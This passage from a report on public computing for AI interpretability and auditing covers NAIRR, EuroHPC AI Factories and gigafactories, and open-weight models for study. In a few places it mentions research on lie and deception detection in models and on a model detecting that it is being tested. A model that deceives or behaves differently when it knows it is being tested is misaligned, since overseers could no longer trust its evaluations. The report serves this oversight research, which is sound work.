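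Companies contribute cloud computing, software and access to their models. Their support can be temporary. In the same catalogue, Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park offered cloud computing, but the offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were paused.

### Whether an auditor can apply

Non-profit auditors based in the United States are eligible for the NAIRR pilot, as are universities and government bodies, according to the call for proposals in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Startups and small businesses need a federal grant, so a commercial auditor without one may have to ask for an exception. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, which excludes most foreign auditors. A few machines are open only to US citizens, and others may have their own conditions. Both versions of the CREATE AI Act would keep non-profits eligible.

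Auditing also fits the programme's subject areas. Dahan and colleagues give "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work. But NAIRR requires users to make their research products openly available, which would be difficult for an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement or found a dangerous flaw.

If an auditor plans to test a contributing company's model, that company's representative on the matching committee might see the proposal before the work begins. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can ask NSF to hide their proposals from outside partners, but an auditor who needs credits from the company can't use this option.

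### GPU time and company credits

For interpretability, the kind of resource matters more than its dollar value. GPU time gives a researcher white-box access to any open-weight model that fits on the machine.

Credits for OpenAI or Anthropic models usually provide only black-box access, as do services that run an open-weight model on a company's computers and return only text. Credits are useful for behavioural tests, which may need many thousands of prompts.

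Some company donations permit white-box work. Microsoft offers A100 GPUs to selected NAIRR projects, and Voltage Park offers H100s. Applicants who want to study internals should therefore request GPUs, from either the government or a company, and check that the machine can run interpretability software.

### A worked example

Award sizes vary, and Dahan and colleagues give no typical figure for research. Their only worked example is a class of 150 students who each need a GPU for 20 hours, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. A research project could receive more or less, but the figure helps show what an allocation provides.

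Suppose a researcher has 3,000 GPU-hours to study Llama 3.1 405B. A server with eight H200s can hold the model at 16 bits. Every hour on the server uses eight GPU-hours, so the allocation lasts

3,000 ÷ 8 = 375 hours,

or nearly 16 days of continuous running. If the researcher reserves the server for eight hours each working day, it lasts just over nine weeks.

The H100s in NAIRR's catalogue are less convenient. A standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, so eight of them can hold the model only at reduced precision. At 16 bits it needs two servers, and the hours run out twice as fast:

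| Model | Memory for weights | H100s, in servers of eight | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8 bits | 405 GB | 8 | 375 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bits | 810 GB | 16 | 188 hours |
| Kimi K3, as released | about 1.6 TB | 24 | 125 hours |

Some experiments would use very little of this 3,000 GPU-hour allocation. The vLLM-Lens lie-detection test used about 1.2 GPU-hours on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5, so the allocation would cover about 2,500 repetitions, excluding the time to load the model. Larger jobs would exhaust it quickly. Goodfire used about 480 GPU-hours to record activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, so the allocation would cover six such recordings, with almost nothing left to train a sparse autoencoder on the results.

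### The project record

NSF has counted more than 800 research projects since the pilot began. Bruch's total of about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states is probably higher because it includes people who received resources for teaching. The programme has grown quickly, as NSF counted just over 400 research teams in September 2025.

These totals are not broken down by subject, so they don't show how many projects concern interpretability, safety or auditing. The pilot's website lists awards with abstracts, which someone could classify by hand, but the result would depend on how they defined each category. For example, a project that tests a medical model for errors might or might not count as safety research. A count would also need to record how much GPU time each project received, since one large study of a model's internals could use more than dozens of small ones.

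The operations centre may eventually publish better figures, because NSF requires it to tie its measures of success to the programme's four goals, including interpretability. But most of the measures NSF suggests are general, such as users served, patents, new companies and acknowledgements in conference papers. The centre could do well on all of these without supporting any interpretability research.

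### Whether the scale is adequate

NAIRR is arguably large enough, because studying a model takes much less computing than training one. If the 1,360 H100-class GPUs ran all year, they would supply almost 12 million GPU-hours. The pilot has taken on about 360 teams a year on average, so an equal division would give each team some 33,000 GPU-hours, enough to run Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits for more than five months. Even a tenth of that share would greatly expand what a group with one 48 GB GPU per researcher could do.

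Donations add to the NAIRR pilot's computing capacity. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), Voltage Park promises a million H100 hours, enough to run one eight-GPU server for 14 years.

But the 1,360 GPUs are the total in those supercomputers, and NSF also allocates time on some of the machines through its ordinary programme for scientists in every field. NAIRR's own users include researchers in agriculture and drug discovery, who may need large amounts of computing too. The average is therefore far above what most teams can expect. The number of good proposals that the committee rejected or cut back would be a better guide to the shortage.

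The budget is also too small to keep the equipment current. Congress provides $30 million a year, or $60 million over two years, while the Task Force wanted to invest $750 million in new resources over the same period. In a letter to Congress that AIP reported in May 2026, the Coalition for National Science Funding described NAIRR as "currently in a small pilot phase". The coalition campaigns for a larger NSF budget, so it has an interest in stressing the shortfall, but the sums support its description.

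*US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) proposes that universities lend NAIRR spare time on their own machines in return for computing time, access to results or research funding. This might help NAIRR meet some of the demand from smaller projects, but it would help less with studies of the largest models, because few university machines can hold one.

NAIRR is probably adequate for a group that wants to run a few well-planned experiments on a model with several hundred billion weights. It looks inadequate for projects that need many GPUs for months, such as training sparse autoencoders for every layer of Kimi K3. For auditors, the wait may be a greater obstacle than the hardware, because a research allocation can take almost four months to arrive and the developer may have released a newer model by then. Start-up allocations arrive much sooner, but Texas Tech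 University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) notes that their size is capped.

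## The EU AI Factories and gigafactories

An AI Factory is a public supercomputer for AI work, with data services, training courses and staff who help people use it. Eligible users pay nothing. The programme belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with EU and national money. EuroHPC JU can set the rules for its own share of each machine, unlike NAIRR, which depends on machines that other bodies own.

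The programme mainly aims to help European companies build and use AI. University interpretability groups can still get a lot of computing time, often more than they could use, but they get it as scheduled jobs, which suit some experiments much better than others.

### The machines in service

EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, along with 13 antennas, which are smaller support centres that rely on a linked factory's supercomputer. EuroHPC JU has selected these sites, but many do not yet have their main machine. *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation from March, lists 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, with the factories expected to start work gradually during 2026. In November, EuroHPC JU's board was still approving the tender for one new machine, PIAST.

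All of EuroHPC's working supercomputers are on the November 2026 list of the world's 500 fastest, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC JU gives rankings for 11, which suggests that 11 are running. The fastest, JUPITER in Germany, ranks fifth. EuroHPC JU often gives a total of 12, but that includes Alice Recoque in France, which will not arrive until 2027.

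A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, on a fast network. Most of EuroHPC's GPU nodes have four GPUs each, so a very large model has to run across several nodes. A model with 700 billion weights, slightly larger than DeepSeek-R1, needs 700 GB at 8 bits or 1.4 TB at 16 bits:

| Machine | GPU memory per node | Nodes at 8 bits | Nodes at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | 384 GB | 2 | 4 |
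| LUMI (Finland) | 512 GB | 2 | 3 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 256 GB | 3 | 6 |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 256 GB | 3 | 6 |
| MeluXina (Luxembourg) | 160 GB | 5 | 9 |
| Discoverer (Bulgaria), newest GPUs | 1,128 GB | 1 | 2 |
| Alice Recoque (France), due 2027 | 1,728 GB | 1 | 1 |

These are again minimum figures, but six nodes are a tiny part of Leonardo, which has 13,824 GPUs. Memory is therefore not an obstacle on the larger machines if the researcher's software can split a model across nodes.

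### Routes to free computing time

EuroHPC JU has three access routes for industry and several for science. The table combines amounts from the National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) with the 2026 timetable for the science routes in IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. The last column shows how long each allocation would last running the 700-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on six Leonardo nodes, or 24 GPUs. Leonardo is only a common basis for comparison, since each route has its own list of machines.

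| Route | Amount | Use within | Wait for a decision | Continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (industry) | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 2 working days | 9 days |
| Fast Lane (industry) | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days | 17–87 days |
| Large Scale (industry) | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3–12 months | 2 weeks after deadline | 87 days or more |
| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after deadline | 139 days or more |
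| Benchmark | 200–2,500 node-hours | 3 months | 3 weeks | 1–17 days |
| Development | 800–4,500 node-hours | 12 months | 3 weeks | 6–31 days |
| Regular | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months after deadline | 139 days or more |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months after deadline | the full year |

The smallest AI for Science award provides about 80,000 GPU-hours, counting each hour on a four-GPU node as four GPU-hours. That is almost 27 times the 3,000 GPU-hours in NAIRR's worked example.

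AI for Science is the obvious choice for a university group. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to scientists with or without EU funding, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded research projects. It offers time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina, all of which can hold the model. Technical staff and outside experts review each proposal for excellence, impact and quality of implementation. The call had six deadlines in 2026, so a group that has just missed one may wait about three months in all. High demand may also make some parts of the machines unavailable.

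A small group may find it hard to justify the minimum award of 20,000 node-hours. Development Access is a better size for many interpretability projects and requires only a technical check. It is meant for developing and improving code, so it would suit a team adapting a tool to very large models, but perhaps not one that only wants to apply an existing tool. Benchmark Access is for measuring how well code runs. A group could use it to check whether the model loads and how quickly it responds before applying for a larger allocation.

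Commercial auditors can use the industry routes, but university groups cannot do so on their own. A small auditor may find access easier in Europe than in the United States, where NAIRR generally expects startups to have a federal grant. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes a short, non-competitive application for startups, small firms and beginners. The allocation would run a 700-billion-parameter model for nine days, which is enough for a first set of probes. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* covers small firms that already know how to use a supercomputer, and its maximum allocation would run the same model for almost the whole three months. Large Scale awards depend on a judgement of innovation and impact, and few audits would need that much computing.

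The auditor would still have to present the work as innovation. A new method for detecting deception in models should qualify, but a routine check for a paying client might not. Non-profit auditors could apply under AI for Science if they count as research institutes.

EuroHPC JU accepts applicants from EU members and many associated countries, including the UK, Switzerland, Israel and Ukraine, although the rules can differ for newer machines. Users generally agree to acknowledge the programme in publications, help publicise their results and submit a final report. These duties are lighter than NAIRR's requirement that users share their research products openly, but individual calls may add conditions.

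### Scheduled jobs and live experiments

On most supercomputers, a researcher submits a script and waits for the scheduler to find free nodes. The job then runs for a limited time and releases the nodes. An allocation is a budget of hours, so it does not guarantee that nodes will be free at a particular time.

Batch jobs work well for recording activations over a million tokens, training a sparse autoencoder or patching every layer for a long list of prompts, because the researcher knows the instructions in advance and doesn't need to watch. They work badly for exploration, where a researcher patches one layer, looks at the answer and decides what to try next, because each new job has to load the model again.

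NDIF keeps models loaded for everyone to use. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Europe could have a similar service. The team installed NDIF's server software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs. Between 12 May and 25 June 2025, 16 researchers from seven countries used it through NNsight. The team had chosen them from 29 applicants, partly based on whether their experiments would fit on the hardware.

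The server held three models on eight GPUs. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, used one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used two, and a 70-billion-parameter version used the other five. Models could not share a GPU, so some memory went unused. Activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods. Most of the work used the two smaller models, which many researchers could have run on their own equipment.

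Use grew to more than 700 requests in one day near the end, and most requests succeeded. Models sometimes froze, and those that spanned several GPUs occasionally crashed. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. Of those who gave feedback, about half thought the service had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third thought it had saved 30–50%, and one person thought it had saved more than 50%. These proportions could come from just six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people replied. The study is good evidence that a small university can run such a service for six weeks, but it provides little evidence of how much research the service makes possible.

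In a side experiment more relevant to the AI Factories, the team hosted Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, on eight AMD GPUs that the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg lent from its own supercomputer. Each GPU has 192 GB of memory, for a total of 1,536 GB, which is enough for a 700-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

NDIF's software relies on Docker, a program for packaging and running applications. The computing centre did not allow Docker because it can give users too much control over a shared machine, so the team had to rebuild the core of the service with Apptainer instead. They also had to switch from Nvidia's GPU software to AMD's, but this took only minor changes. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use LUMI, which has AMD GPUs.

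The scheduler was a more basic problem because its jobs end after a fixed time, while a service like NDIF must be ready whenever someone sends a request. Heithoff and colleagues call the two incompatible and did not attempt a full deployment.

The number of hours would not prevent it. Keeping the 700-billion-parameter model loaded on six Leonardo nodes for six months would take

6 × 24 × 182 = 26,208 node-hours,

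which is near the lower end of an AI for Science award. The computing centre would have to agree to leave the job running. Some EuroHPC machines already have areas for long-running services, including MeluXina's cloud module and a "persistent compute partition" on Arrhenius in Sweden. A public service could keep its website and queue there, but it would also need a few GPU nodes that the scheduler does not take back.

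After the trial, the team planned to keep the Ansbach server open to selected users and was negotiating for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University. All participants who gave feedback wanted continued access.

### The gigafactory tender

A gigafactory would be a much larger, mostly private data centre in which public bodies buy computing time. None exists yet. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU opened the competition for up to seven gigafactories in at least seven EU countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

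The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, describes two sizes of project. Lot 1 is for up to four medium-sized sites, and Lot 2 for up to three larger ones. Both would grow in two phases:

| | EU money per site, phase 1 | EU money per site, phase 2 | Minimum GPUs, phase 1 | Minimum GPUs, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 | up to €100 million | up to €400 million more | 25,000 | 75,000 |
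| Lot 2 | up to €200 million | up to €800 million more | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The GPU numbers are in Nvidia H100 equivalents and come from EuroHPC JU's preliminary June briefing for bidders. Eighteen H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, can hold the weights of a 700-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so even the smallest first phase could hold well over a thousand copies. Sites of this size make sense for training new models and serving millions of customers, but interpretability research needs only a small fraction of one site's capacity.

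*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment or commit to buying computing time of the same value. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. The tender uses the purchase commitment, so a private consortium raises the money and builds the site knowing that the EU and national governments will be customers once it opens. Their share of the computing time depends on how much they pay.

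The headline budget for the gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €10 billion is public and the rest private. If all seven projects go ahead, the EU will contribute €1 billion to the first phase and €4 billion to the second. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the €4 billion depends on a post-2027 EU budget that governments have yet to adopt. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) puts the money committed so far at about €1 billion and notes that the chips will still be American.

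Gigafactory bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days, so the absence of offers does not prove a lack of interest. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, but kept the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December.

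EuroHPC JU allows about seven weeks to evaluate bids and up to 18 months to build. On that schedule, a Lot 1 site would probably not open before the second half of 2028. Researchers planning a project now will probably need to use the existing supercomputers.

The gigafactories may eventually be more convenient for interpretability than those machines. The June briefing asks bidders to offer direct access to the hardware, interactive notebooks and ready-made services for running models. Researchers with direct access could install NNsight or vLLM-Lens, which they could not do on a ready-made service that returns only text.

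### Industrial aims and outside scrutiny

Gigafactories are intended for startups, established companies, universities and public authorities. The regulation makes the EU's share of computing time free for public bodies, small firms' private innovation projects, and industrial research under certain EU programmes. It also reserves some resources for EU-funded research, which gets priority in scheduling.

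It reserves no computing time for AI safety research or for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest general-purpose models. The AI Office could presumably apply as a public body. EuroHPC JU's board can also write special rules for "strategic" projects and for security, which might one day cover safety testing. The current AI Factory routes have no separate quota for safety either, although the AI for Science call mentions ethical AI as a focus.

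The UK has been more explicit about who gets priority on its AI Research Resource, a national group of AI supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, the same family as JUPITER's. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the resource. Independent auditors benefit less because they have to apply for time like other researchers. British university groups can also apply to EuroHPC's science calls.

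In the EU, industry gets the fastest access to computing time. A startup can get 5,000 GPU-hours in two working days, while a university group must write a proposal for expert review and wait at least several weeks for a large award. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes the factories' support as free help for small firms and startups. The gigafactories will depend even more on business, since most of their income must come from commercial customers. According to Open Future, the tender allows global cloud companies to become major early customers and keep control of the services they run there, so hosting a closed model in Europe would not in itself open it to auditors.

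The industrial focus still helps researchers because it funds machines they can share. Axner (2026) reports that EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 each, though this covers every field of science and includes nodes without GPUs. Any well-prepared group that studies large open-weight models has a realistic chance of getting enough time.

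A European version of NDIF would need a very small share of the programme's resources. Six nodes contain less than 0.2% of Leonardo's GPUs, and the software already exists. EuroHPC JU would need to choose a site, let the service run without a time limit and pay a few people to maintain it. In November 2026 its board approved a call for proposals to develop a software stack for the AI Factories, which offers a suitable opportunity.

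## The open-weight models available for study

Researchers can use EuroHPC and NAIRR machines to study any model whose weights they can download. As of late 2026, some of these models are only months behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest are Chinese, and their developers rarely publish the training data.

### The strongest models in late 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best overall results of the open-weight models. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' tasks, it came first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models. At the same precision as Kimi K3, its weights would be about 1.6 TB and fit on two servers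 with eight H200s each.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, across hundreds of subject areas. The weights of both models are public, so researchers can run the same prompt through each and look for internal changes that the extra training caused.

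Some standard tools need adapting for models with hybrid linear attention. Kimi K3 uses this design (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*), and K3.1 Pro presumably does too. An ordinary attention block compares each new token with all the earlier ones and keeps a record of every token. A linear attention block instead updates a fixed-size summary as the model reads. A hybrid model combines the two, which saves memory on long texts. But some methods, such as IBM's check for prompt injection, measure how strongly a token attends to an instruction, and that measurement is not directly available from a linear block.

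Other strong open-weight models include GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Amazon's Ergo is an American alternative.

### How far they trail closed models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from both countries. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and that it was about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025.

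CAISI arrives at such comparisons by combining a model's results on many tests into one ability score. The scale is set so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The individual results, in per cent, vary a lot:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
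| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on science questions, but all four models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them well. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as the best closed model. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot have trained on its answers. The gap is also large on ExploitBench, which is public, suggesting that a test's difficulty affects the gap at least as much as leaked answers do.

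Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found a similar pattern. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores on an earlier version of the company's index: 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60% of it uses tests or answers that developers cannot see. Opus 5.5 again scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, but K3.1 Pro scored only 46. The gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12, but not purely because tests or answers were hidden, since the new index also has different kinds of tasks.

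The next-best open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are much weaker on this index. Both scored 32, below the 36 of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). Anyone who wants an open-weight model close to the best closed ones therefore depends heavily on one company.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the number of days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A lag of three months may be compatible with a gap of 12 points, although it sounds much better, because closed models have been improving so fast.

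The best model to study also depends on the behaviour in question. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.3 seems a better choice for research on hacking. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it six to seven months behind closed models.

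These comparisons measure what models can do. Two models with equal scores may still work differently inside.

### Three degrees of openness

Most leading developers of open-weight models release the final weights, the code needed to run them and a technical description. These releases are enough for all five basic operations, from reading activations to training sparse autoencoders.

Some developers also release checkpoints saved during training. The Chinese company Baichuan released them for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, but did not release the training data. Researchers can use these checkpoints to see when a feature appeared, but not which texts the model had been trained on by then.

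The most open models come with their training data and code as well as their weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) names the Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM families. A researcher can search the training data for texts that may cause a behaviour, remove them and train a new model to see whether the behaviour disappears.

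Full openness currently means giving up a lot of capability. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and the largest Olmo 3 model, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025, has 32 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost 90 times the size of that Olmo model. Retraining costs also limit what researchers can do with published data. Many university groups could train a small model several times, but none could easily repeat the training of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

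### Which claims each kind of model can support

Michaelov and colleagues argue that the choice between a closed and an open-weight model determines which conclusions a study can reach. They identify three problems with closed models.

They call the first the versioning problem. A company can change a model without renaming it, or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime. Results differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Critics noticed that the numbers in the original test were all prime, so the models may only have changed their usual guess. Their behaviour still changed, and both GPT-3.5 versions have since been retired.

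Downloaded weights stay the same, but hardware, software and numerical precision can still affect the results. For example, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its setup worked.

A chat product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. This creates a credit assignment problem, because if the product is good at arithmetic, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the calculator is producing the answers. With open weights, a researcher can run the model without these additions.

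The information restriction problem is that closed products return text but usually not the full list of probabilities behind it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something to replace it. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is some other word. Text output shows only the word the model chose. Asking the model directly which option makes more sense tests its ability to answer questions, which may be a different skill from understanding the situation.

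Michaelov and colleagues draw these conclusions for six research aims:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
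| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means the developer or the researcher would have to solve some of the three problems. Evaluation requires a stable version. Comparison also requires separating the model from the rest of the product, and an explanation based on outputs requires solving all three problems.

Some abilities may exist only in closed models, but Michaelov and colleagues argue that nobody should accept claims about a closed model's performance without evidence that the researchers dealt with these problems. That is a reasonable rule for science, but auditors often want to know how a product behaves with its filters and hidden instructions in place. Michaelov and colleagues do accept closed models for research on how deployed systems affect people, and for showing that a harmful behaviour can occur, since one clear example is enough.

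The "No" for internal mechanisms applies to closed models as companies currently offer them. Companies could remove much of the obstacle without publishing the weights by giving researchers de facto white-box access to a fixed version of a model.

### Why open weights are enough only sometimes

Open weights let researchers test claims about how a particular model works. If they suppress a direction in the activations and the model stops detecting that it is being tested, they have good evidence that the direction contributes to that behaviour. Others can repeat the published experiment on the same weights.

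To establish where a model's mechanism for recognising tests came from, a researcher would need the training data or checkpoints as well as the finished weights. The model may have learned from published examples of tests or from rewards during post-training, and both could leave similar traces in the weights.

Missing training data can also weaken a claim about what a model currently represents. Suppose a probe separates true statements from false ones with high accuracy. If the true statements appeared often in the training data and the false ones did not, the probe may be detecting familiarity rather than truth. Testing it on sentences unlikely to have appeared in the training data would help, but researchers cannot confirm that those sentences are new without access to the data.

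Researchers need to study several models to support claims about large models in general. Developers set a model's initial weights at random, so two training runs with the same data and code can produce different internal mechanisms. A finding in Kimi K3.1 Pro might be a general feature of large models or an accident of one run. Michaelov and colleagues recommend comparing runs with different random starting points, but few groups can afford to train a large model more than once.

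### Publicly funded open models

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced $75 million for the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science project, or OMAI, and Nvidia added $77 million in support. Ai2 leads the five-year project with four universities. The project is meant to produce a family of models for American scientists that can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and to publish the training data, code and documentation along with the weights.

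The $152 million averages about $30 million a year, roughly what Congress gave the NAIRR pilot in 2026. That is a lot for academic research but little for training models that compete with the best commercial ones. OMAI will probably be useful for interpretability mainly because it is open. A moderately capable model with complete records would let researchers study how internal mechanisms develop, which they cannot do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

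The European Union supports the development of large models through contests. In a 2024 competition, four winning companies shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on EuroHPC supercomputers. One of them, Tilde of Latvia, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in 2025. A newer contest is for models with at least 400 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

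A model of this size needs far more computing time than EuroHPC normally awards. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, while EuroHPC's largest ordinary award is about 12 million. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size could need much less than Llama did. For interpretability, the release terms matter as much as the size. If the winner published only the final weights, Europe would gain another large open-weight model but no new way to study how such models learn.

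### Dependence on Chinese models

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says Chinese companies are now "the global default for open-weight AI". Researchers who rely on their models face political risks in both China and the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a rule could cut researchers off from newer models, though they would still have the weights they had already downloaded.

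That warning appears in a joint report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an investigation into how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, where the models come from and whether their developers copied American ones. The committees received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor.

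The report acknowledges that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. It finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. It also warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary tests may miss.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committee report's 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The report has no legal force, so Congress or federal agencies would have to act on it.

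A ban limited to contract work would probably not directly affect the National Deep Inference Fabric, which offers DeepSeek-R1, because NSF funds it through a grant to a university. NAIRR is more exposed because some of its resources come from national laboratories that contractors run for the government, and from companies that may hold federal contracts. These organisations might stop allowing Chinese models on their machines if they could not easily separate research from contract work.

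Congress could also extend the ban to grants. The report compares Chinese AI to Huawei equipment, and a 2018 law on that equipment restricted both federal contracts and grant spending. A similar law on AI models could force the National Deep Inference Fabric to remove DeepSeek-R1 and prevent NAIRR projects from running Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A university supercomputer probably doesn't count as an agency system, even if NSF paid for it, but it is less clear whether a national laboratory's computer does.

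If American services lost all Chinese models, general interpretability research could continue on Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's open-weight models or Amazon's Ergo. By Raschka's measure, replacing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo would put researchers another 84 days behind the best closed models. Researchers who study the Chinese models themselves would lose more. Ordinary tests may miss important differences in those models, according to the report, which is a strong reason to examine their internals. The systematic evaluation recommended in the report would also require running them. A ban would therefore need an exemption for research and testing.

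## What auditors can see inside closed models

Auditors of Claude, GPT or Gemini can run only the experiments that the developer allows, whereas anyone with enough GPUs can run any experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro because its weights are public. In most of the audits that developers allowed in 2026, auditors sent prompts to a model before its release, sometimes with the safety filters switched off. Developers have generally kept the activations in-house.

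### The case for white-box audits

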